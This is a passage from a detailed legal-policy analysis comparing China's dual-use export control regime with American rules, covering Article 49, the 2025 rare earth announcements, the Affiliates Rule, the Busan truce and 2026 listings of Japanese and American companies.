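The law did not clearly stop companies in third countries from supplying a listed party, but MOFCOM has since closed that gap through its listing notices. When it added 14 European organisations in July 2026, it also barred suppliers outside China from giving them dual-use items of Chinese origin, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026) reports that MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation. But according to CMS, the ministry also presented the listing as a response to EU sanctions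 on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities, a reason unrelated to how the European organisations used Chinese goods.

The Regulation introduced the Watch List for buyers who fail to cooperate with a check or send documents in time, leaving MOFCOM unable to verify the end user or end use. Exporters can still sell to them, but only under single licences, and must submit a risk assessment with each application. If the German toolmaker ended up on the Watch List, MOFCOM could keep its supplier waiting indefinitely without refusing a licence. For a factory with small stocks, the delay might be as damaging as a refusal. MOFCOM can take buyers off the list if they later cooperate, and can move buyers to the Control List if it finds that they meet the conditions for it.

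This is close to the American Unverified List. It also helps settle whether Chinese officials may visit end users abroad, which the Export Control Law left unclear. Article 17 of the Regulation refers to "on-site verification of the exporter or end user", and most end users of Chinese exports are abroad. But the Regulation cannot require a foreign government to let Chinese inspectors in.

Article 38 of the regulation requires Chinese citizens and organisations to report any foreign government's request for an export control visit and bars them from accepting it without MOFCOM's consent. Covington traces this requirement to a 2007 MOFCOM notice. Violators can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan in serious cases, and in the worst cases MOFCOM can suspend the company's business. CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例案」について（改訂2版）* (2022) warned that a similar clause in the draft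 could subject companies in China to conflicting demands from the two governments, since BIS lists buyers that it cannot check.

### Penalties

The Export Control Law sets the main fines, usually five to ten times the value of an unlicensed export. The Regulation extends that range to serious failures to report, for example when an exporter learns that the end user has changed and does not report it. It also requires freight companies, customs brokers, online platforms and banks to report suspected violations, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan if they do not. Anyone who encourages or helps others to evade the rules can be fined three to five times their illegal gains.

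Article 28 of China's Export Control Law allows investigators to enter business premises, copy correspondence, seize goods and check bank accounts. The official translation appears in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)*.

### Article 49: goods outside China

The Export Control Law mentioned re-export without defining it. Article 49 of the Regulation covers transfers between places outside China, when the goods go to "specific" countries, regions, organisations or individuals. It has three limbs:

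- **Content:** dual-use items made abroad that contain, incorporate or are mixed with specific dual-use items of Chinese origin.
- **Production:** dual-use items made abroad using specific technologies or other dual-use items of Chinese origin.
- **Origin:** specific dual-use items that themselves come from China.

The origin limb is ordinary re-export control. In *CHINA*, Yang and Tong, lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, treat Announcement 46, which imposes a duty on foreign resellers, as the first use of this limb. The dispute among lawyers is about the other two limbs, which apply to goods made outside China.

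Some commentators see the Regulation's re-export controls as Chinese versions of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法に基づく「両用品目輸出管理条例」が公布、12/1施行（速報）* (2024) compares them to American re-export controls and names both rules. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (2024), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, suggests that the American rules inspired them. It says Beijing might now be able to control, for example, an electric car battery made in Mexico with Chinese graphite. Covington is more cautious, finding "echoes" of one rule and "rough parallels" with the other.

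Squire Patton Boggs, by contrast, argues that the Regulation introduces neither rule. It points out that MOFCOM "may require" compliance and that the article's wording repeatedly restricts it to specific goods, places and parties. The firm therefore expected the article to serve as a legal basis for occasional announcements. Yang and Tong likewise argue that the article applies only after an official announcement, and only to embargoed destinations or parties that China has singled out.

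The wording supports Squire Patton Boggs's reading of Article 49. An American exporter's foreign customer can use published tests to work out whether a product is subject to the EAR, and if the tests are met, the duty exists without any further decision by BIS. Under Article 49, a foreign manufacturer has no duty until MOFCOM decides to impose one. The Chinese text is even looser than the English translation, which has foreign operators "comply with" the relevant provisions. Geopolitechs notes that the original uses *canzhao* (参照), meaning to apply by reference, a term Chinese legislators use for matters that a law does not directly cover but that are logically related. MOFCOM can therefore decide which duties to extend abroad and when.

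CISTEC and Geopolitechs have the better case on what the article covers, but its match with the American rules is imperfect. The content limb sets no percentage and no method of calculation. Suppose a German company sells a €2,000 motor containing €30 worth of Chinese magnets, or 1.5 percent Chinese content. An American-style threshold of 25 percent would exempt the motor, but MOFCOM could control it under Article 49 if it qualifies as a dual-use item. Article 49 has no "de minimis" exemption, meaning an exemption for amounts too small to matter. MOFCOM's 2017 draft of the Export Control Law was closer to the American rule because it provided for a set share of the product's value.

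The content limb is also narrower than the American de minimis rule because it covers a foreign product only if that product is itself a dual-use item, while the American rule can apply to any foreign-made product. The size of this difference depends on whether "dual-use item" means an item on the unified list or anything that meets the Regulation's broad definition, which includes civilian goods that also have military uses. Geopolitechs' Mexican battery would qualify much more easily under the broad definition.

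The production limb is broader than the foreign direct product rule because it does not require the product to be the direct result of Chinese technology. The phrase "other dual-use items" could include equipment or cutting tools as well as know-how, so the limb might cover a Korean factory that shaped a dual-use part with a controlled Chinese diamond tool. It is narrower because the technology or tool must come from China. The American rule can also cover chips made on a machine built outside the United States, if the machine is a direct product of listed American technology. The Chinese text does not appear to cover goods made on a machine built in Vietnam with Chinese technology.

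The legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods is also uncertain. Yang and Tong point out that the Export Control Law does not address such goods, and they can explain Article 49 only by supposing that its drafters interpreted "re-export" in the law very broadly. According to Orrick, the same word in Article 48 of the Regulation seems to mean sending out goods that were previously imported, as in European law. If it has the same meaning in the law, the law gives Article 49 little support.

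MOFCOM first used the two disputed parts of Article 49 in October 2025, and the result partly supported both sides. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), now suspended, was a specific announcement of the kind Squire Patton Boggs had predicted. But it set a content threshold of 0.1 percent, covered goods made with Chinese rare earth technology and applied to exports to every country outside China. The word "specific" had not confined the article to embargoed destinations and listed parties, as Yang and Tong expected. Article 49 is best understood as allowing the ministry to create rules like the American ones, including stricter ones, by announcement.

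### The two systems side by side

The comparison below covers the American rules for dual-use items and the Chinese rules under both the Export Control Law and the Dual-Use Regulation.

| Feature | United States | China | Relation to the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act; BIS's regulations | Export Control Law; State Council regulation; MOFCOM announcements | Copied in outline |
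| Reach | American goods anywhere, and foreign-made goods that meet published tests | Exports from China, and goods abroad when MOFCOM invokes Article 49 | Copied the types of reach; departed by making them discretionary |
| Party lists | Entity List and Unverified List | Control List and Watch List | Copied, but only for importers and end users of dual-use items |
| Thresholds for foreign-made goods | 25 percent, 10 percent or zero | None in the Regulation; MOFCOM can set one in an announcement | Departed |
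| Exceptions | Many licence exceptions, most of which exporters apply themselves | A few types of shipment, with registration each time | Copied on a small scale |
| Deadlines | 90 calendar days to decide or refer to the president, excluding some steps | 45 working days, with wide exclusions | Copied the idea of a limit; departed on its length and exclusions |
| Publication of reasons | Explanations of rules and listings in the *Federal Register*; licence decisions confidential | Short announcements with general grounds | Departed |
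| Review by courts | Very limited | None for licence refusals | Close to the American model, but stricter |
| Retaliation clause | None in the Export Control Reform Act | Article 48 of the Export Control Law | Departed |
| Foreign inspectors | BIS seeks checks abroad and lists buyers it cannot check | MOFCOM does the same, and companies in China need its consent to accept foreign checks | Copied and extended |
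| Party and military bodies | The Defense Department votes with other departments; no role for a political party | Communist Party leadership; Central Military Commission approves some major decisions | Departed |

China also adopted a broader version of the American rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country. Orrick points out that the American rule covers only technology and source code, while the Chinese definition of an export includes a Chinese person providing any dual-use goods, technology or services to a foreign person.

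Both systems restrict judicial review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which companies challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that BIS violated the constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but a judge is unlikely to reconsider whether a listing was sensible. Chinese exporters cannot challenge a licence refusal in court.

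American exporters get fuller explanations than Chinese exporters do. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its chip rules in the *Federal Register* with its reasoning and often a request for comments, even when the rules take effect before the comments are in. MOFCOM may consult companies when it revises the item list, but Article 11 of the regulation does not require it to. It must notify applicants in writing when it refuses a license, but Article 17 does not mention giving reasons.

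Article 3 of the Regulation requires export control work to follow the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, a phrase that does not appear in the Export Control Law. The article specifies no Party body or procedure, so its effect on individual cases is hard to tell. The Central Military Commission's role has a clearer practical effect, because applications sent to it have no deadline.

### What scholars find distinctive

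According to RSIS, China's strength lies in raw materials and their processing rather than in frontier technology. Svetlicinii and Wen similarly describe China's approach as "few but precise", with a short list focused on strategic products such as gallium, tungsten and rare earths. They conclude that China drew on the American rules for foreign-made goods but adapted them to its own interests.

This difference in position affects which rules each government needs. The United States is strong in the tools that make chips, so a rule based on how a product was made gives it the widest reach. China is strong lower in the supply chain, in materials that end up inside the finished product, so a rule based on content suits it better. The threshold has to be low because a small magnet accounts for little of a motor's value. China also uses a production rule, since it leads in the technology for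 refining rare earths and making magnets, so the difference between the two regimes is one of emphasis.

RSIS also regards wide discretion and opacity as deliberate features that let Beijing tighten, loosen or suspend controls as diplomacy requires. The wording of Article 49 and the fluid term "interests" fit this interpretation. It is less clear that the opacity is deliberate, because a young system with few licensing staff would also produce unexplained delays. Svetlicinii and Wen stress the burden on companies, which must choose suppliers and partners without knowing when Chinese rules will apply abroad.

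American officials also have wide discretion over whom to list and how strictly to review licence applications, and they can change the policy at short notice, as BIS did for Nvidia's H200. But foreign manufacturers can at least look up in advance the tests that determine whether American jurisdiction applies.

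## The rare earth controls of 2025 and the truce

### The April tariffs and seven rare earths

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from most of the world, including 34 percent on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced its own 34 percent tariff and issued several export measures. MOFCOM put 16 American organisations on the Control List (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), and the government added 11 to the Unreliable Entity List (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026).

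In April, MOFCOM also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It had done the same for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium in February, according to a summary by Pillsbury. The April order, Announcement 18, covers the metals, many of their alloys, their oxides and other compounds, and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. It also covers sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chipmakers use as a source of atoms to coat wafers with thin films. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the most common strong magnets, is not on the list. Neodymium magnets without added dysprosium or terbium therefore need no licence, but makers of car motors and missiles usually need the heat resistance that those two metals provide.

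The order took effect the day MOFCOM issued it and applied to every destination. Unlike Announcement 46, it did not name the United States. The timing still strongly suggests a link to the tariffs announced two days earlier, although the list was so technical that officials had presumably prepared it beforehand.

### Trading licences for chip software

Over the following days the United States raised its tariffs by another 91 percentage points and China matched the increase, bringing each side's new tariffs to 125 percent. In Geneva on 12 May they agreed to cancel the 91 points and suspend a further 24 for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a translated essay by Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing who advises MOFCOM. Whether this promise covered the rare earth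 licensing requirements was open to dispute, because MOFCOM had introduced them during that period but as a general security control. MOFCOM kept them in force.

On 13 May BIS declared that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It later softened its press release to a warning about risks, but Cui says it did not change the guidance. At the end of May American officials told three large suppliers of chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers. They also paused licences for sales to COMAC, China's state aircraft maker, and blocked three shipments of ethane. Press reports that Cui cites described these steps as pressure on China to speed up its rare earth exports.

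The two governments settled the matter in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve export licence applications that met its legal requirements, and the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions. Washington had long maintained that export controls were security measures and not open to negotiation, and Cui thinks London was probably the first time it compromised on this. Cui argues the Chinese case throughout, but the sequence of events supports this point. American officials restricted chip design software in May and traded the restriction away in June, which is hard to explain if they thought the software sales themselves were the danger.

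The link between minerals and Nvidia's H20 chip is looser. The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the United States barred its export in April. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, the company announced that the government would start licensing exports of the chip. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the sales on security grounds.

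Further talks in Stockholm produced another 90-day extension of the tariff suspension. On 12 August MOFCOM lifted its measures against 12 American organisations on the Control List and extended its suspension of measures against 16 others. But each government kept adding the other's companies to its lists. BIS added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List on 12 September, two days before talks in Madrid, and 11 more the day after the talks ended. On 25 September China put three American organisations on the Control List and three on the Unreliable Entity List.

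### The Affiliates Rule

Until 29 September 2025, an Entity List entry covered the named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found and listed that firm too. BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, which it published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Under the rule, a foreign company automatically faces Entity List restrictions if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. BIS took the standard from the Treasury, which had used it in financial sanctions for years.

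The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. In BIS's example, company A owns 35 percent of company C, and company B owns 15 percent. A and B are on the Entity List and C is not, but the rule covers C because the two stakes total 50 percent. If BIS reviews applications for A under a presumption of denial and those for B case by case, it reviews those for C under a presumption of denial.

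Company C in turn owns half of company D. The rule tests ownership one level at a time, so it covers D too, even though A and B together have only a 25 percent economic interest in D (half of 50 percent). It also extends the special versions of the foreign direct product rule to companies that a footnoted party half owns, so those companies can lose access to foreign-made goods as well as American ones.

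An exporter is liable for a violation even if it did not know who owned its customer. If it knows that a listed party owns a stake in the customer but not how large the stake is, it must find out, get a licence or find an applicable licence exception before shipping. BIS acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer name every restricted company. It allowed certain transactions with newly covered companies to continue for 60 days, and let those companies ask for an exemption.

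BIS expected the extension of the Entity List to produce about 170 more licence applications a year. Cui estimates that it raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Both figures can be roughly right, because a company that cannot trace its customer's owners may give up the sale instead of applying. Cui reports that some American firms suspended business for this reason.

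### Nexperia

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia as soon as the rule took effect on 29 September. The next day, the Dutch government froze Wingtech's powers to run Nexperia.

Cui attributes the order to American pressure and calls it an example of how the new rule harmed Chinese investors. The Dutch government cited governance failings at the company. The date alone does not prove that the rule caused the order, since governments seldom prepare such a step overnight. But the rule did give the Netherlands a strong reason to separate the company from its Chinese owner.

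China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factories in China, which cut off manufacturers elsewhere that bought older types of chip from them. An American ownership rule had already exposed Nexperia, a European company, to a loss of American supplies. China could block the exports without leading in the technology because the factories were on its territory.

### The announcements of 9 October

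On 9 October China issued seven measures together. Geopolitechs lists them and their starting dates, which the table summarises.

| Measure | What it covered | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement 55 | Superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and equipment to make them | 8 November |
| Announcement 56 | Equipment and raw materials for the rare earth industry | 8 November |
| Announcement 57 | Five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
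| Announcement 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, battery materials and production equipment | 8 November |
| Announcement 61 | Listed rare earth goods outside China | 9 October for goods of Chinese origin, 1 December for others |
| Announcement 62 | Rare earth technology | 9 October |
| Unreliable Entity List notice | 14 foreign organisations | 9 October |

Most of the 14 organisations were defence companies. One was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how and where they were made. It had found chips from TSMC and Samsung in Huawei's Ascend 910B, a finding that led to an American investigation of TSMC. By listing the firm, China cut off a source of evidence for American enforcement.

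China's technology catalogue had already prohibited or restricted the transfer of much rare earth know-how across the border. Announcement 62 also required a licence to share it with foreigners inside China, including through teaching, joint research or employment. Chinese citizens and companies needed a licence to give substantial help to any foreign rare earth mine, refinery, magnet plant or recycler, even if the help involved no controlled item. This last requirement closely resembles the American rule of October 2022 on citizens who support advanced chip production in China.

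Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November and controls on "critical software" (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025). A senior American official told the *Financial Times* that China could not have devised such a complex system in two weeks and had used the Affiliates Rule as an excuse. Cui concedes that China had been preparing extraterritorial controls for some time, and the State Council had authorised them a year earlier in Article 49 of the Dual-Use Regulation. MOFCOM may well have had the licensing scheme ready and added the ownership clause after 29 September. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* treats that clause as a direct response to the American rule.

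### Announcement 61 and the 0.1 percent test

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required organisations and individuals outside mainland China, including those in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, to get a licence from the ministry (MOFCOM) before exporting certain goods to anywhere except China. Its three parts correspond to those of Article 49.

The content rule worked like the American de minimis rule. It covered listed goods made abroad if listed rare earths of Chinese origin made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. One part of an annex listed the goods, and another listed the rare earths that counted towards the threshold.

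For example, a Japanese company buys dysprosium metal from China and uses it to make neodymium magnets. Each magnet sells for $10 and contains $1 worth of dysprosium. Dysprosium therefore makes up 10 percent of the magnet's value, so the company needs a Chinese licence to sell the magnets to Germany. The neodymium does not count towards this share, wherever it comes from, because it is not on the list.

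A German company puts four of the magnets into an electric motor that sells for $400. The motor contains $4 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 1 percent of its value, so the company needs a licence to export it to the United States. An American manufacturer then uses six of these motors in a robot arm priced at $30,000. The arm contains $24 worth of dysprosium, or 0.08 percent of its value, which is below the 0.1 percent threshold. If the manufacturer cut the price to $24,000, the arm would reach the threshold.

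The usual American threshold is 25 percent, though the United States had no set threshold before March 1987, according to Cui. China combined a very low threshold with a short list of products.

### What the annex covered

Some accounts gave the impression that the order covered any product with a trace of Chinese rare earths. Even the headnote to CSET's translation speaks of dual-use items containing "trace amounts". The annex to MOFCOM's order is much narrower. Its list of foreign-made goods has only these entries:

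- samarium-cobalt magnets
- neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium
- parts, components and modules that contain either type of magnet
- sputtering targets made with samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium

The order would not cover headphones with plain neodymium magnets or a camera lens polished with cerium. The annex lists yttrium only as a metal and in targets, so the order did not cover the yttrium oxide that protects the inside of chip-etching machines. The five rare earths in Announcement 57 are not in the annex.

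The entry for parts, components and modules is the hardest to interpret. A motor clearly qualifies, but a robot arm may be a module of a production line or a finished machine. MOFCOM attached a model declaration for exporters to give their customers, which suggests a broader scope because it refers to any item that "can be used independently" and exceeds the threshold. Mayer Brown therefore advised companies to test finished products too. The two texts also differ slightly on the threshold, which is 0.1 percent "or more" in the order and "more than 0.1%" in the declaration.

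The same entry could have put foreign manufacturers at a disadvantage. Under MOFCOM's guidance on the April licences, electronic components made by further processing the magnets can leave China without a licence. Read literally, Announcement 61 would have required a Japanese company to get a Chinese licence to export such a component to Germany, while a Chinese competitor could have exported the same component without one. The order's security purpose does not explain this difference, though MOFCOM might have removed it in later guidance.

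### Chinese technology and Chinese goods

The production limb covered goods in either part of the annex if they were made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets. In CSET's translation, the rare earths must also come from China, which would narrow the limb considerably. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* and White & Case read the Chinese-origin requirement as applying to the technology instead. Their reading is better because it matches Article 49. On that reading, a refinery in Malaysia that used Chinese technology to separate terbium from Australian ore would have needed a Chinese licence to sell the terbium oxide to Japan.

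This provision is the counterpart of the American foreign direct product rule, which Cui traces to 1959. Unlike the American rule, it did not cover goods made with particular equipment, although Article 49 would have let MOFCOM include them.

The order's origin rule required a licence to re-export any Chinese-made item listed in the annex. The equivalent American rule covers all American goods, while the Chinese rule covered only those in the annex. Foreign buyers already had to promise not to pass controlled items on without Chinese consent. The order turned this promise into a legal duty for anyone abroad who held the goods.

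Foreign companies could apply for a licence directly through MOFCOM's online system, whereas only the Chinese exporter can apply for ordinary exports from China. The Chinese version of their documents would be definitive. They also had to give each new recipient a declaration of the percentage of Chinese rare earths and the obligations that came with it. They needed no licence for emergency medicine and disaster relief, but had to email MOFCOM within ten working days of the export.

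### Military users, affiliates, chips and AI

MOFCOM would refuse applications "in principle" if the goods were for a foreign military user, or if they might serve a military purpose, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. This applied to the armed forces of every country, including China's partners, whereas Clause I of Announcement 46 covers only the American military, and American military end-user rules also target particular countries. MOFCOM did not define a military user, and the Chinese lawyer Mengyun Qiu writes in CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026) that this makes it difficult for companies to check their customers. The military-user clause was probably the most serious one in the order for a European arms maker whose missiles need samarium-cobalt magnets.

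The same policy of refusal applied to parties on the Control List and the Watch List and to subsidiaries in which they held 50 percent or more. The resemblance to the Affiliates Rule is obvious, but the two rules differ in several ways:

| | Affiliates Rule | Announcement 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods affected | Whatever the owner's Entity List entry covers | Rare earth items under the order |
| Several listed owners | Their stakes are added together | No provision for adding stakes |
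| Buyers that officials could not check | Left out | Included through the Watch List |
| Effect | The owner's licence requirements and review policy | Refusal in principle |

BIS had left the Unverified List out of its rule, reasoning that a subsidiary may not have failed a check itself. China's rule was stricter because it included the Watch List, and it was harder to obey because MOFCOM had never published a name from that list. But the Chinese rule affected far fewer companies. Cui counted 82 organisations on the Control List in October 2025, 74 of them American and eight from Taiwan, and MOFCOM had lifted or suspended its measures against 28 of the American ones.

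MOFCOM chose case-by-case review for rare earth goods intended for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. The same review applied to goods for the equipment and materials used to make such chips, and for developing AI with potential military uses. The order's preceding clauses, by contrast, provide for refusal. Qiu nonetheless advises companies that MOFCOM would generally refuse applications for these chip and AI uses too.

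Geopolitechs calls these thresholds nearly identical to the American ones, which is true only for logic chips, where BIS set its limit at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation in 2022. For flash memory, the American limit was 128 layers and the Chinese limit was 256. BIS also set a limit for working memory, which Announcement 61 did not, and refused licences for Chinese-owned plants by default. The Chinese clause was therefore milder as written, but it would have given MOFCOM a say over supplies to the most advanced chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea and to the companies that equip them. According to a source cited by Geopolitechs, ASML was already lobbying the Dutch and American governments about the order.

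### Which extraterritorial order came first

Sources disagree about which Chinese order was the first to apply outside China. The lawyers Yang and Tong consider Announcement 46 of December 2024 the first use of Article 49's provision on origin, while White & Case and Jones Day say Announcement 61 was first. These claims are largely compatible when stated more precisely.

Announcement 46 was the first to impose a specific duty on people abroad. Announcement 61 then introduced coverage of foreign-made products and a licensing procedure for foreigners, and was the first published order to use all three parts of Article 49. White & Case's statement that MOFCOM had never exercised extraterritorial jurisdiction in export controls before Announcement 61 is too broad, because Announcement 46 already bound people abroad.

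South Korean media reported that after the April licences took effect, Chinese authorities sent letters to South Korean manufacturers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods. The letters threatened sanctions if the companies sold equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors. Geopolitechs considers this the real first use of China's rule on foreign-made goods and compares the letters to those BIS sends to impose licence requirements on individual companies. If the reports are accurate, China was making demands about foreign-made products six months before Announcement 61, but by private letter and without a published threshold.

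The order's content and production rules never took effect, because MOFCOM suspended the whole order on 7 November, more than three weeks before they were due to start. The origin rule had been in force for four weeks.

### The terms of the truce

Negotiators worked out the terms of the truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two governments released no joint text, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, so the terms have to be pieced together from their separate summaries and the orders that followed.

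According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the October controls worldwide, end its investigations of American chip companies and allow exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories to resume. It would also restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl and buy American soybeans. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year and cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points. Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025) adds that the United States would keep 24 percentage points of its reciprocal tariffs suspended for another year.

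| Measure | Status under the original terms |
|---|---|
| **China** | |
| Announcements 55 to 58, 61 and 62 | Suspended from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
| Announcement 46, limits on mineral exports to the United States | Suspended from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |
| Announcement 46, ban on exports to American military users | In force |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
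| Licensing of tungsten and four other metals, February 2025 | In force |
| **United States** | |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 |
| Chip rules of 2022 to 2024 | In force |

The White House claimed that the deal went further. It announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The Japan Times (2025) reported the passage as referring to controls of April 2025 and October 2022. China introduced no mineral controls in October 2022, when the first American chip rules were issued, so the White House probably corrected its text.

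Both versions overstate what China gave up. Exporters still legally needed a licence, and MOFCOM still decides who gets a general licence and can suspend or revoke it. Some later reporting has obscured this. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne, can be read to mean that China paused the April controls along with the October ones.

Suspending a control did not always restore free trade. China suspended its ban on dual-use exports to the 16 American organisations it had put on the Control List in April, but exporters still had to apply to MOFCOM before selling to them.

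As part of the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Affiliates Rule from the regulations. Its order, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), would restore the rule automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. China's commerce ministry called the suspension an important step and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). They had not settled the question a year later, when *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) postponed the rule's return to January 2027 and China extended its own suspensions.

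## Controls under the truce, November 2025 to December 2026

The truce suspended only some export controls, and both governments kept using the rest. In the thirteen months after the Busan meeting, China banned dual-use exports to the Japanese military, barred dozens of foreign organisations from buying Chinese dual-use goods and drafted controls on large AI models. The United States let Nvidia sell China a much faster chip than before, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in other countries' data centres.

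### The measures against Japan

Japan was not a party to the truce. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for Japan to use force in support of an ally. Beijing demanded that she retract the statement, but she did not. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM issued Announcement 1, which restricts dual-use exports to Japanese military users, for military uses, and to any other buyer or for any other use that may strengthen Japan's military capabilities (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026).

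The last of these categories has no equivalent in Announcement 46, whose ban covers only American military users and military uses. Suppose a Japanese university with no defence contracts orders a controlled alloy for research on turbine blades. The university is not a military user, but better blades could end up in fighter engines, so the Chinese exporter can't be sure the sale is legal.

On 24 February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on the Control List, including a shipbuilding subsidiary of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and 20 on the Watch List, including Subaru. According to MOFCOM, the Control List notice also forbids people outside China from passing Chinese dual-use items to the listed organisations. Jiang and Xiong describe the organisations on the Control List as the core of Japan's defence industry, including military research and training institutions and makers of warships,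 aircraft engines and radar. Those on the Watch List are mostly civilian manufacturers, trading companies and research bodies whose products could have military uses.

Subaru, best known for cars, also builds helicopters for the Japanese army. A Chinese company that wants to sell Subaru dysprosium magnets for car motors now faces stricter checks under the Watch List and must promise in writing that the magnets will not strengthen Japan's military. Companies first saw what the list meant in practice when China added Japanese firms to it.

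MOFCOM added 20 more Japanese organisations to each list on 29 June. Global Trade Alert (2026) counts 16 new names on the Control List, but MOFCOM's statement gives 20. One of the organisations added was the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. It presumably buys few Chinese dual-use goods, so its listing looks mainly symbolic.

MOFCOM says that the measures are meant to stop Japan's "remilitarization" and its acquisition of nuclear weapons. The ordinary purpose of export control is to keep dual-use goods from foreign militaries, and the names on the Control List fit that purpose fairly well. But in June the ministry justified the new listings by saying that Japan had failed to correct its conduct since February, which suggests that it was also using them to change Japanese policy. The Chinese government announced its 2026 restrictions,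 cited the laws behind them and named the buyers, whereas in 2010 it denied that there was any embargo.

The truce did not protect European organisations either. MOFCOM added seven to the Control List in April 2026, according to Global Trade Alert, and 14 in July. Including Japanese and American organisations, it made at least 71 additions between February and July, only ten of them American.

### The Pentagon's list and ten American companies

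On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department added 65 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, to its list of "Chinese military companies". The list restricts the department's own purchasing and is not an export control. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the department may not contract with listed companies and, from 30 June 2027, may not buy goods or services that they produce.

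China responded on 22 June, when its finance ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, mostly defence contractors. The ban closely mirrors the American measure. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* describes it as largely symbolic, because most of the 46 already faced Chinese restrictions and the big contractors had almost no Chinese government business to lose.

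MOFCOM's own measure mattered more. It put ten American companies on the Control List:

- **Rare earths:** MP Materials, which operates the Mountain Pass mine in California, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing a magnet supply chain
- **Drones and related technology:** Aveox, Red Cat Holdings, Teal Drones, Jaia Robotics and IMSAR
- **Established defence and aerospace suppliers:** Ball Aerospace & Technologies, Oshkosh Defense and L3Harris Maritime Services

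An unlisted American magnet maker can still buy Chinese dysprosium if its supplier gets a licence under the April 2025 rules. USA Rare Earth, which is listed, can buy it only if MOFCOM approves the sale as a special case, and a trader in Japan may not resell Chinese dysprosium to it either. Washington has backed MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to reduce American dependence on China, and the listing makes it harder for them to use Chinese materials while they build up their own supply.

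Squire Patton Boggs wrote that Beijing had not formally called the measures retaliation, but the ministry came very close to doing so. China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the listing was necessary to "respond to" the additions to the Pentagon's list, a reason unrelated to how the ten companies had used Chinese goods.

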